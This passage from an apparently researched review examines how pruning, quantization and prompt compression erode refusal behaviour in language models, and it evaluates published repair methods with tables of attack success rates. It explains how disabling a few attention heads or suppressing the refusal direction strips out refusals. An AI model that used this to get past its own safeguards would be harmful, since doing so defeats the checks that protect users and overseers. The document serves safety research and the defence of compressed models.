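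Safety-critical weights in attention layers may be even more concentrated. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, units that draw information from earlier tokens in parallel. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, disabled the 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat one at a time. Disabling most heads made almost no difference, but disabling the most important head for each harmful request, about 0.006% of the parameters, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. The effect was weaker in Vicuna-7B, where the rate rose from 27% to 55%. Llama-2's scores on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

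Zhou and colleagues also found that the most important heads overlapped substantially between Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, which derive from the same base model. When they replaced all of Llama-2-Chat's attention weights with those of the base model, which has had no safety fine-tuning, the model remained almost as safe. This suggests that the heads develop the ability to detect relevant features of a request during pretraining, and that safety fine-tuning trains other parts of the model to respond to those features with a refusal.

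Which heads count as safety heads depends on how researchers look for them, though. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads in two ways and got two top-ten lists with little overlap. Wei and colleagues found that the activations of more than half of Llama-2's heads could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy, but that this accuracy was a poor guide to which heads the model needed for refusing. The concentration of safety in a few heads may also be a result of current training methods rather than a general property of language models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) proposes a training method that spreads safety across more heads.

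*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the idea of a separate safety region. It compares how different kinds of fine-tuning change a model's weights. The main directions of change for helpful and harmful training overlapped strongly, and the study found no set of directions specific to safety. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues' central result, because a model may need a few particular weights to refuse even if its safety training isn't stored in them. Another of Wei and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They tried to protect the weights most important for safety by freezing them, about two thirds of the model, and fine-tuned the rest on 100 ordinary examples. The attack success rate still rose to 89%, compared with 94% when nothing was frozen.

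Pruning plausibly damages safety-critical weights in particular. With ordinary calibration data, it deletes the weights that matter least for ordinary text, and Wei and colleagues' method for identifying safety-critical weights excludes those that rank near the top on such text. Rounding changes nearly every weight a little and doesn't disable a whole head. Kaya's experiment with shuffled rounding errors provides weak evidence that the location of the error may still matter. Shuffling the error within groups of 64 weights keeps its size in each part of the model but destroys its exact pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, three shuffled versions lowered compliance by 4.8 points on average, about half the effect of the real error, whereas three versions with random noise raised it by 2.5 points. This could easily be chance, given so few versions and individual results from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

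### The margin between refusing and answering

When a model begins a reply, it gives each possible first token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose that for some harmful request the token "I", as in "I can't help with that", scores 12.0 and "Sure" scores 11.8. If these are the only serious candidates, the model chooses "I" with probability σ(0.2) = 0.55, or always if it is set to take the most probable token. If rounding lowers the first score by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.15, the scores become 11.85 and 11.95. Each score has changed by less than 1.3%, but "Sure" is now the most probable token, so a model set to take that token begins to answer the request instead of refusing it.

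Kaya reports that Qi and colleagues (2025) found refusal to be concentrated in the first few tokens, so the rest of the reply tends to follow its opening. In a clear-cut case, with the two tokens scoring 14.0 and 9.0, the same error would have lowered the probability of refusing only from 99.3% to 99.1%.

The example also shows why a model's ability can look intact. The probability of the original first token falls from 0.55 to 0.475, which adds about 0.15 to the loss on that token. Averaged over a 200-token reply whose other tokens are unaffected, the increase is 0.0007 per token, which would hardly change a perplexity score.

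*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this idea into a formula. Suppose the original margin between two options is m, and that compression adds a random error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The probability that the preferred option changes is then

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If s is 0.3, the request with a margin of 0.2 flips about 25% of the time, and the one with a margin of 5 practically never does. The study tested the formula on quantized reward models. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 88.9% of the flips occurred where the original margin was smaller than 2s.

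Reward models don't refuse requests, so this supports the thin-margin account only indirectly. Razan and Shivam (2026) provide more direct evidence. Kaya reports that they compared first-token margins before and after 4-bit quantization, and that the refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model. But random noise predicted fewer flips than they observed, so real rounding error is not purely random. *The Vulnerability Window* found a similar shortfall in some language models used as judges. For Qwen2.5-3B with simple 4-bit rounding, the formula predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did.

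Compression can cause a net loss of safety even when it flips some refusals to answers and some answers to refusals. If a model refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and compression flips 10% of its refusals and 10% of its answers, it loses 95 refusals and gains 5, so its attack success rate rises from 5% to 14%. If the model had refused only 500, the same flip rates would leave its attack success rate unchanged. Random errors therefore reduce safety more in a model that refuses nearly all harmful requests, provided that it refuses many of them by a narrow margin.

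Compression may shrink margins as well as add noise. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), Wu and colleagues (2026) proposed that quantization shrinks them roughly linearly. Shrinking a margin without reversing it doesn't change which token is most probable, so it affects the output only when the model samples. If a margin of 2.0 in favour of refusing shrinks to 1.6, the chance that a sampled response starts with an answer rises from 11.9% to 16.8%.

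Thin margins are consistent with Kaya's finding that Q4_K_M changed the judge's label for 15.8% of prompts in Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5% in Llama-3.2-3B without a significant net shift in either. But they don't explain why his main 4-bit format pushed one model towards harmful answers and the other towards refusal. Explaining that requires knowing what the particular error changes inside the model.

### The refusal direction

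The best-known candidate is the *refusal direction*. As a model processes a prompt, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, known as the *residual stream*. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded the residual stream for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

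$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This gives one candidate vector r for each layer and token position. The researchers kept the vector that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, suppressing the chosen vector's direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the vector made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma-7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

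If one direction largely controls refusal, a compression error that pushes activations the wrong way along it could affect refusals without changing most other behaviour. Researchers measure this push by the *projection*, which is how far the activations extend along the direction.

A single refusal direction is a useful simplification for diagnosis, but later work shows that it does not fully describe refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found that a family of directions can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction that marks a request as harmful from the one that triggers a refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced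 the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Chhabra and Khalili measured how compression changes the refusal direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The direction's similarity to the original was at least 0.99 after 8-bit quantization or AWQ, but between 0.34 and 0.90 after pruning. They conclude that this difference explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

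The paper's own results undermine that conclusion, because calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than ordinary calibration did, yet produced safer models. Similarity to the original direction was 0.35 with refusal calibration and 0.54 with ordinary calibration for Llama-2, and 0.73 and 0.90 for Llama-3. Some of the apparent movement may also come from the method. In every pruned model with a similarity below 0.9, the procedure had picked its vector from a different layer or token position than in the original model, so the comparison mixes the effect of pruning with the effect of changing the layer or position.

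Compression can also shift activations along a direction without changing the direction itself. Kaya measured projections in his quantized models and found that, as expected, the real rounding error lowered the projection in Qwen2.5-3B, which produced more harmful content, and raised it slightly in Llama-3.2-3B, which refused more. But a smaller projection didn't reliably mean more compliance. In Qwen2.5-3B, the projection fell by 0.80 with the main 4-bit format, but it also fell by 0.61 to 0.66 in two other versions whose behaviour didn't become more harmful. The correlation between projection and compliance across versions was −0.44 in Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.10) and −0.54 in Llama-3.2-3B (p = 0.047). The projection may help explain why a compressed model changed, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether the model refuses.

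### When only the prompt is compressed

A different kind of compression makes it possible to study the signal for refusal without damaging any of the model's weights. In *context compression*, a separate network called an encoder turns a long text into a short list of vectors, and the language model reads the vectors in place of the text. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire user requests in this way. Most real systems compress only long documents and leave the user's request as text, so this was a stress test. They used two encoders, ICAE and ARC, and measured the share of harmful requests that each model refused (in per cent, so here higher is safer):

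| Model and encoder | HarmBench, text | HarmBench, compressed | AdvBench, text | AdvBench, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 99.0 | 77.0 | 99.6 | 91.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 57.5 | 16.5 | 62.7 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 84.0 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 28.5 | 23.5 | 42.9 | 31.5 |

Nguyen and Lin attribute the failure to the training objective, which rewards these encoders for preserving a text's meaning but not for preserving whatever triggers a refusal. To check what had changed inside the two models that used ICAE, they fitted a refusal direction for each layer on uncompressed prompts. Harmful requests that the models refused as text had strongly positive projections onto this direction. After compression, the average projections of these requests turned negative and resembled those of requests that the models answer.

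They then tried to restore the missing signal. They encoded each training prompt twice, once as written and once with a note that it violated safety guidelines, and averaged the differences across prompts. When the model was in use, they added this average to the compressed request, scaled by a small classifier's estimate of how likely the request was to be unsafe. For Mistral on HarmBench, the refusal rate rose from 16.5% to 24.0% at the weakest setting, 39.5% at the next and 57.5% at the strongest, which matched the rate for uncompressed text. On AdvBench, the strongest setting gave 81.2%, above the original 62.7%.

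So the model could still refuse, and a fairly simple signal was enough to make it do so. The experiment doesn't prove that the fall in projection caused the lost refusals, because the added signal came from the note about safety guidelines, not from the direction Nguyen and Lin measured. Their judge model also recorded only whether the model refused, so answers to a garbled version of the request would count as lost refusals too. And because the language model's weights never changed, the study can show that refusal may fail for lack of a signal, but not that this is why it fails in quantized or pruned models.

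### How large a repair each explanation calls for

The thin-margin explanation most clearly predicts that a small repair will be enough. In the toy case, "Sure" led by 0.1 after rounding, so any correction that shifts the balance toward refusal by more than 0.1 restores the refusal without the model having to relearn what is harmful.

If safety is concentrated in a few weights, a small repair can also work, but only when compression damaged those weights and someone can identify them. Their overlap with the weights that support utility makes them harder to isolate, which is a problem for any repair that restores individual heads or weights. The objective mismatch is of little use for estimating the size of a repair. It mainly implies that better calibration data will prevent some of the damage, as in the pruning experiment.

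Chhabra and Khalili tried to repair their pruned models without retraining by slightly strengthening the original refusal direction in the output weights of one layer. For Llama-2 pruned with ordinary calibration data, this cut the success rate of the suffix attack by 41%, from 24% to about 14%. The rate had been 9% before pruning, so the repair reversed about two thirds of the increase. Accuracy on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

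The same repair did much less for a version of Llama-2 pruned by weight size alone. That model complied with 60% of plain requests, up from 16% before pruning, and the repair lowered the rate only to about 48%. Its average accuracy was also lower, at about 54% compared with 61% for the version pruned with Wanda. These results are consistent with small corrections working only until compression damages the abilities that refusal relies on, but the evidence is limited to two models and 100 test requests.

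Small corrections can also make models refuse harmless requests. When Nguyen and Lin left out the classifier and added their signal to every request, the models refused many safe prompts, Llama-2 most of all.

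## Can restoring a few components bring safety back?

On the evidence so far, restoring a few components brings back part of the lost safety. The best-documented method restores fewer than one in 5,000 of the weights that pruning deleted. Across six models, it reversed about a third of the rise in attack success and used almost no extra memory. A related method for quantization leaves chosen weights unrounded. It scored better on some tests, but its main version keeps most of the model at full precision. Both methods rely on the finding that some weights matter more for refusing than for ordinary tasks.

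### How Hierarchical Safety Realignment works

*Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) presents a repair method for vision-language models, which attach an image encoder to an ordinary language model. The researchers pruned only the language model, which holds 85% to 96% of the weights. The repair requires access to the original model because it copies the missing weights from it.

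The first step looks for attention heads that matter for safety. Li and colleagues switch off one head of the original model at a time, by scaling its weights almost to zero, and measure how much the model's response to harmful requests changes. For a single request, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities with the head, p, and without it, p′:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

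The sum runs over the possible next tokens t. Suppose the original model starts its reply with a refusal 90% of the time and with compliance 10% of the time. If removing a head changes these probabilities to 50% and 50%, the head scores 0.37. If they only change to 88% and 12%, it scores 0.002.

To score a head on a whole dataset, the researchers compare activations instead. They collect activations with and without the head, extract the main directions from each set, and add up the angles between them. The heads with the largest totals go on to the second step. Zhou and colleagues developed this scoring for text-only models. The score reflects any change in how the model responds to harmful requests, so a head that the model needs just to read the request would also score highly.

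The second step picks individual weights within those heads. Li and colleagues call these weights "neurons", but each is a single entry in a weight matrix. Every weight gets two importance scores, both calculated with the formula from a pruning method (Wanda, SparseGPT or SNIP). SNIP's formula multiplies a weight by the slope of the loss. The *safety* score comes from harmful images and instructions paired with refusals, and the *utility* score from harmless ones paired with ordinary answers. For most models, Li and colleagues used 128 examples of each kind.

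Let S^s(q) be the top q% of a layer's weights by safety score and S^u(p) the top p% by utility score. Pruning keeps S^u(p) and deletes the rest, so p is 50 at 50% sparsity. The repair restores the set

$$S = \big(S^s(q) \cap S^u(p_{\max})\big) \setminus S^u(p)$$

where p_max is larger than p. In words, a weight returns if it ranks high for safety and fairly high for utility but narrowly missed the cut when the model was pruned. Here are ten invented weights, ordered by utility:

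| Weight | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Safety rank | 3 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

With p = 50, pruning keeps A to E and deletes F to J. With q = 40, the safety set is A, D, F and I. With p_max = 70, the wider utility set is A to G. Only A, D and F belong to both sets. Pruning kept A and D, so the repair restores only F. Weight I ranks fourth for safety but ninth for utility, so it stays at zero.

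### How much safety came back

Li and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, mostly at 50% sparsity. They used a judge model to label the answers to 500 harmful requests from SafeBench and 468 from Ch³Ef, then averaged the two attack success rates. They measured utility as the average score on MMBench, which asks multiple-choice questions about images, and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents.

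For Qwen2.5-VL, pruning with Wanda raised the average attack success rate from 1.88% to 14.47%, and the repair lowered it to 11.02%. The *recovery ratio* expresses such a result as a share of the loss:

$$\text{recovery ratio} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{pruned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{repaired}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{pruned}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{original}}} = \frac{14.47 - 11.02}{14.47 - 1.88} = \frac{3.45}{12.59} = 27.4\%$$

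ASR stands for attack success rate. A ratio of 100% means the repaired model is as safe as the original, and a ratio above 100% means it is safer. At 27.4%, nearly three quarters of the safety loss remains, and the repaired Qwen2.5-VL still complied almost six times as often as the original.

The table shows all six models after pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates in per cent, and the last is the change in utility, in points, from the pruned to the repaired model.

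| Model | Original | Pruned | Repaired | Recovery ratio | Utility change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.88 | 14.47 | 11.02 | 27.4% | +0.01 |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.77 | 22.24 | 16.78 | 35.3% | +1.21 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 14.69 | 17.60 | 14.57 | 104.1% | −0.32 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 15.30 | 18.12 | 17.09 | 36.5% | −0.33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3 | 12.85 | 17.71 | 16.99 | 14.8% | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 2.69 | 8.98 | 7.93 | 16.7% | −1.94 |

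Pruning had raised LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral's rate by only 2.91 points, so its 104% recovery ratio reflects a small gain. Qwen2-VL regained nearly twice as many points, but its ratio was 35%. When the loss is this small, a few answers can also change the ratio a lot. Three more refusals on SafeBench would add about ten percentage points to Mistral's ratio.

The Mistral figure of 104% is also the best of several that Li and colleagues report for that model. With other cut-offs or numbers of heads, the ratio ranged from 36% to 90%. They compared these settings on the same benchmarks that produced the 104%, so the ratio for new requests is probably lower.

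The repair restored very few of the deleted weights, from 0.016 per ten thousand for Qwen2-VL to 1.8 per ten thousand for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna. For Qwen2.5-VL it restored 0.02 per ten thousand, or roughly 7,000 of about 3.5 billion. Utility usually changed little, although Llama-3.2-Vision lost 1.94 points of utility while its attack success rate fell by 1.05 points. Neither utility benchmark measures over-refusal, so part of the safety gain could have come from the models becoming more cautious even towards harmless requests.

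The choice of pruning method mattered more than the repair, at least for Qwen2.5-VL, the one model on which Li and colleagues compared three methods:

| Pruning method | Attack success, pruned | Attack success, repaired | Utility, pruned | Utility, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 14.47% | 11.02% | 88.56 | 88.57 |
| SNIP | 6.36% | 4.17% | 88.74 | 88.76 |
| SparseGPT | 3.10% | 2.68% | 87.26 | 87.25 |

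The model pruned with SNIP was safer and more capable before any repair than the model pruned with Wanda was after repair. Pruning with SparseGPT reduced utility by 1.3 points more than Wanda did, but left the attack success rate close to the original 1.88%. Because this repair requires the original model, a developer could instead prune that model again with a different method.

With 2:4 pruning, the repair recovered about 21% of the lost safety in both Qwen models. But every restored weight becomes a third non-zero weight in its group of four, which breaks the pattern that lets the hardware run faster.

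### What the restored weights do

Li and colleagues also repaired Qwen2-VL at three levels of sparsity:

| Sparsity | Attack success, pruned | Attack success, repaired | Recovery ratio | Utility, pruned | Utility, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10.69% | 10.01% | 17% | 82.79 | 82.65 |
| 50% | 22.24% | 16.78% | 35% | 76.10 | 77.31 |
| 60% | 27.05% | 25.61% | 7% | 48.17 | 63.37 |

They suggest that pruning at 40% did too little damage for the repair to help much, and that pruning at 60% did too much. That may be right. But at 60%, the repair recovered 40% of the utility lost from the original model's score of 85.92, and only 7% of the lost safety. The weights chosen for their importance to safety mattered more for reading documents and answering questions about pictures.

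This is understandable because the formula selects weights that rank well on both scores, and Li and colleagues infer from their other tests that weights important for safety tend to be important for utility too. But this overlap makes the safety results harder to interpret. When a repair improves a damaged model in general, some of the additional refusals may come from better comprehension of requests. The same could apply to Qwen2-VL with 2:4 pruning, which regained 19% of its lost utility along with 21% of its lost safety.

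Would it help to restore more? In one test, Li and colleagues restored the selected heads completely instead of choosing weights within them. On SafeBench, this reduced the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-VL from 11.2% to 9.4%, while the selective repair reached 9.0% with about one 650th as many weights. For LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3, the rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4% with whole heads and to 9.2% with selected weights. (The paper prints a recovery ratio of 20% for whole heads in this model, but its own rates give 50%.)

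The differences, two answers out of 500 for one model and one answer for the other, are far too small to support Li and colleagues' conclusion that some weights in these heads actively harm safety. The result does suggest that the millions of additional weights contributed almost nothing.

The results for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral are somewhat better evidence for harmful weights. Its attack success rate rose steadily from 14.57% to 16.03% as the researchers restored more weights by widening the safety set from the top 35% to the top 50%. Yet *NLSR* (2024), an earlier repair for fine-tuned models, became less effective when it updated fewer safety regions, so restoring less is not always better. The utility condition in the formula also didn't visibly help LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. With the top 50% for safety, dropping the condition gave an attack success rate of 15.30% and utility of 64.82, while requiring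 the top 70% for utility gave 16.03% and 64.80.

The head scores may help predict safety loss as well as repair it. Across the six models, those with higher total scores tended to lose more safety when pruned (a rank correlation of 0.89). If this holds for other models, a developer could estimate the risk before pruning.

### Text-only models

Li and colleagues tried the repair on two text-only models in an appendix, again pruned to 50% with Wanda. Qwen2.5-7B complied with none of 100 AdvBench requests at first, six after pruning and four after the repair. For Llama-3.1-8B the counts were 4, 23 and 19. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell during the repair by 0.8 points for Qwen and 1.4 points for Llama. The recovery ratios, 33% and 21%, are in the same range as those for vision-language models, but they are based on differences of two and four answers.

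The refusal-direction repair by Chhabra and Khalili is the closest alternative for pruned text models. It lowered attack success in 16 of 20 combinations of pruned model and attack, left it unchanged in three and raised it slightly in one. It also replaces many of the zeros in the layer it changes with nonzero values, so the model loses some sparsity.

Later work on text models has moved towards protecting components during pruning. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, build on a method that chooses which channels (columns of a weight matrix) to skip for each batch of prompts. Their version runs a small sample of the batch's activations a few layers ahead and compares the results with stored activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If the results are more similar to the harmful ones, it keeps the channels that are most active on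 harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, and selects the other channels to keep in the usual way.

At 30% pruning, Llama-2-7B-Chat refused 57% of the test prompts with this protection, 38% with the ordinary method and 32% with random pruning. For Gemma-3-12B, the relative gain over the ordinary method was only 13%. The paper is inconsistent about some of its Llama-2 results. The share of prompts that the model wrongly accepted fell from 31% to 25% in a table but from 35% to 22% in the text. Pruning with this protection saves computation but not memory, because every weight must stay available for the next prompt, which may need a different selection. The protection helps only when the comparison recognizes a harmful prompt.

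When pruning removes whole layers, there are no scattered weights to restore. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) found that small models refused between 66% and 97% of unsafe prompts before this kind of pruning, and between 29% and 51% after it. The study used retraining to repair them.

One likely reason small restorations leave so much of the loss in place is that safety is more concentrated in some models than in others. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* quantized one layer's cache at a time to 3 bits. In several models one layer stood out, but in Mixtral-8x7B, quantizing any one of 19 of the 32 layers reversed more than 10% of refusals, and no layer dominated. In Llama-3.1 the damage built up across many layers, so fixes at single layers could not prevent it. Models built on Llama 3 also had the two lowest recovery ratios in the main experiments by Li and colleagues,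 but this only hints at a link because the two studies damaged different parts of the model.

Another possible reason is that pruning also distorts what the surviving components compute. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (Elluru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared internal features before and after pruning half the weights in the vision components of two models. In LLaVA, 92% of the features appeared in both versions, but the average cosine similarity between the old and new forms of a shared feature was only 0.47. If pruning causes similarly widespread distortion in the language-model part, restoring a few thousand weights could hardly reverse it.

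### Protecting weights during quantization

Quantization rounds weights instead of deleting them, so the equivalent approach is to leave the important ones unrounded. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) keep selected weights at 16 bits and convert the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. Chen and colleagues also tested a mixed-precision variant of their retraining method.

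Critical Weight Protection measures how sensitive a loss L is to each weight θ by the average squared gradient over N examples:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \theta}\right)^2$$

The safety score of a weight is I_safe(θ) − β·I_gen(θ), where I_safe is the weight's sensitivity on harmful requests from AdvBench and I_gen is its sensitivity on ordinary instructions. The constant β, normally 1, sets how much general sensitivity lowers the score. With β = 1, a weight with a safety sensitivity of 0.09 and a general sensitivity of 0.04 scores 0.05. A weight with the same safety sensitivity but a general sensitivity of 0.20 scores −0.11.

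Al Hakim and colleagues compute the fairness score the same way. Its loss is the gap between how well the model predicts stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of a sentence, and they measure general sensitivity on Wikipedia text. They then add the two scores and rank all the weights by the sum.

In the main experiments, the top 60% of weights stay at 16 bits and the rest are stored at 4. This averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the step sizes or any record of which weights use which precision. A model with 8 billion parameters would shrink from 16 gigabytes to 11.2, compared with about 4 under ordinary 4-bit quantization.

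The researchers tested three models on MultiJail, which has the same 315 harmful prompts in several languages. The table gives the percentage of *safe* answers, so higher is better.

| Model | Language | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9 | 45.3 | 54.5 |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1 | 56.0 | 62.4 |
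| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

AWQ lowered the share of safe answers in Korean and Arabic for all three models, but in English only for Llama, so English-only tests can miss a loss of safety. GPTQ, another 4-bit method, lowered Llama's share from 31.9% to 15.3% in Arabic and by 4.6 points in English.

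The protected versions are harder to explain, because they beat the full-precision model in eight of the nine rows. Llama's result in Korean corresponds to a recovery ratio of about 1,000%. Preserving weights can't raise a result above the original, because the protected 60% are identical to the original weights and the method trains nothing. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the rise must come from rounding errors in the other 40%. Kaya also found a Llama model that refused more after 4-bit rounding, but by about 10 points, not 51.

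The judge could also label an answer invalid if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence, so the share of safe answers can rise because a model gives fewer invalid answers as well as because it gives fewer harmful ones. Al Hakim and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal in Korean or Arabic. The safest conclusion is that the mixture of precisions made Llama behave very differently in these languages, for reasons nobody has yet established.

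In the two English tests of compliance, AWQ did little damage, so there was less safety to recover. The clearest repair was for Gemma on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse. Gemma's attack success rate rose from 5.4% at full precision to 8.0% with AWQ, and protection lowered it to 6.6%, a recovery ratio of 56%.

The fairness results are modest. On CrowS-Pairs, a score of 50 means that a model has no preference between more and less stereotyped sentences. With protection, scores differed from those at full precision by at most 1.6 points in English and 0.4 in French, mostly towards 50. In Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, the researchers found that the method generally maintained fairness on a question-answering test, but the original bias scores were already within 0.008 of zero. Gemma had the largest apparent repair, on a test of whether models misjudge comments that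 mention particular groups. AWQ lowered its score from 0.487 to 0.412, and protection raised it to 0.477. All three scores are below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so Gemma could not do this task in any version.

A control experiment gives better support for the selection rule. When the researchers reversed the fairness score to protect the weights that mattered more for general ability, fairness fell below that of ordinary AWQ. They don't report the same control for safety. On Llama-3.1, they also compared their rule with the SNIP score that Chen and colleagues use. SNIP gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer, but their rule did better on fairness and on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests.

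For anyone who only wants to keep the original model's safety, plain 8-bit quantization is a better choice than protecting 60% of the weights. The 8-bit versions of the same three models are smaller, and their MultiJail scores stayed within 3.6 points of full precision in every language. Protecting only 20% of the weights lowers the average to 6.4 bits per weight. At that setting, Llama-3.1 complied with 4.8% of the Do-Not-Answer requests, compared with 6.1% at full precision, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to 73.8%. Al Hakim and colleagues tested this smaller version only on Llama-3.1 and only in English.

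## Can brief retraining repair a quantized model?

In the published tests, brief retraining can repair most of the damage. Chen and colleagues started with a 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that complied with 42.2% of AdvBench requests. After 1.2 GPU hours of training, it complied with 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the full-precision model. That is a recovery ratio of 96%, whereas pruned models regained about a third when researchers copied back a few weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to fixing only the safety-critical weights, but their experiments give this explanation little support.

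### How Q-resafe works

The Q-resafe method first builds its own training data. The full-precision model and the quantized model each answer every prompt in a calibration set. Q-resafe labels the full-precision answer as preferred and the quantized one as dispreferred, so nobody has to compare answers by hand.

When the original model refuses and the quantized model complies, the pair trains the quantized model to refuse. If the two answers are identical, their log-ratios cancel and the pair has no effect. But if the original complies and the quantized model refuses, the pair trains the quantized model to comply. Some pairs of this kind are likely, because Kaya found that 4-bit rounding changes answers in both directions. Training on these labels therefore moves the quantized model back towards the original, including the original's faults. Gemma-7B-Instruct, for example, complied with 9.2%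 of requests before compression and 10.1% after its 4-bit version was repaired.

Chen and colleagues suggest that another well-aligned model can supply the preferred answers if the original is unavailable. The quantized model would then learn to imitate that model rather than the original, which is not strictly restoration.

Next, Q-resafe decides which weights to train. For a prompt x and response y, it scores each weight by

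$$I(W_{ij}, x) = \left| W_{ij} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} \right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 with a slope of 0.6 scores 0.03. Q-resafe averages the scores over the calibration set and selects the highest-scoring share τ of weights, 60% by default. It repeats the selection every 1,000 training steps because the ranking shifts as the model changes.

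This is the SNIP score again, but without the second score that Wei, Li, Al Hakim and their colleagues used to exclude weights that matter for ordinary tasks. Weights the model needs for any sensible answer will therefore rank highly. With harmless prompts from UltraChat, the score mostly measures how much a weight matters for ordinary conversation, so calling the selected weights "safety-critical" is misleading. An appendix mentions a different dataset for finding these weights, a cleaned version of the Alpaca instructions that Chen and colleagues describe as containing both harmful and harmless examples, but the table for the relevant experiment lists only UltraChat.

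Finally, Q-resafe trains a LoRA adapter with the DPO loss, using the unrepaired quantized model as the frozen reference. At step t, it updates the adapter's first matrix by

$$A^{t+1} = M_A \odot \big(A^t - \eta\, \nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\big) + (1 - M_A) \odot A^t$$

and the second matrix, B, in the same way. Here η is the learning rate, and the mask M_A contains a 1 for each entry that may change and a 0 for each entry that must stay as it is. The repaired weights are then

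$$Q^{t+1} = Q^0 + \text{Quant}\big(A^{t+1} B^{t+1}\big)$$

where Q⁰ holds the quantized weights and Quant rounds the correction to the same low-precision format. Because Q-resafe rounds at every step, the loss reflects the model that people will actually run. This avoids the problem of merging a finished adapter into 4-bit weights and losing part of it. However, rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and Chen and colleagues don't explain how they compute useful gradients through it.

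Q-resafe also doesn't explain how it turns a selection of weights into masks for the adapter matrices A and B. Masking entries of A and B is not equivalent to masking individual weights. Take a 2 × 2 weight matrix and a rank-1 adapter with A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂). The corrections to the four weights are a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. Correcting the top-left and bottom-right weights requires all four adapter entries, which also change the other two weights. So Q-resafe probably alters many weights outside its selected set.

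### Does selecting weights matter?

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights selected for training. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat at 4 bits, with recovery ratios calculated from the original model's 0.3%. The original model scored 6.65 on MT-Bench.

| Share selected | Attack success | Recovery ratio | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.6% | 97% | 2.1 | 7.3 |
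| 80% | 1.6% | 97% | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 96% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 88% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
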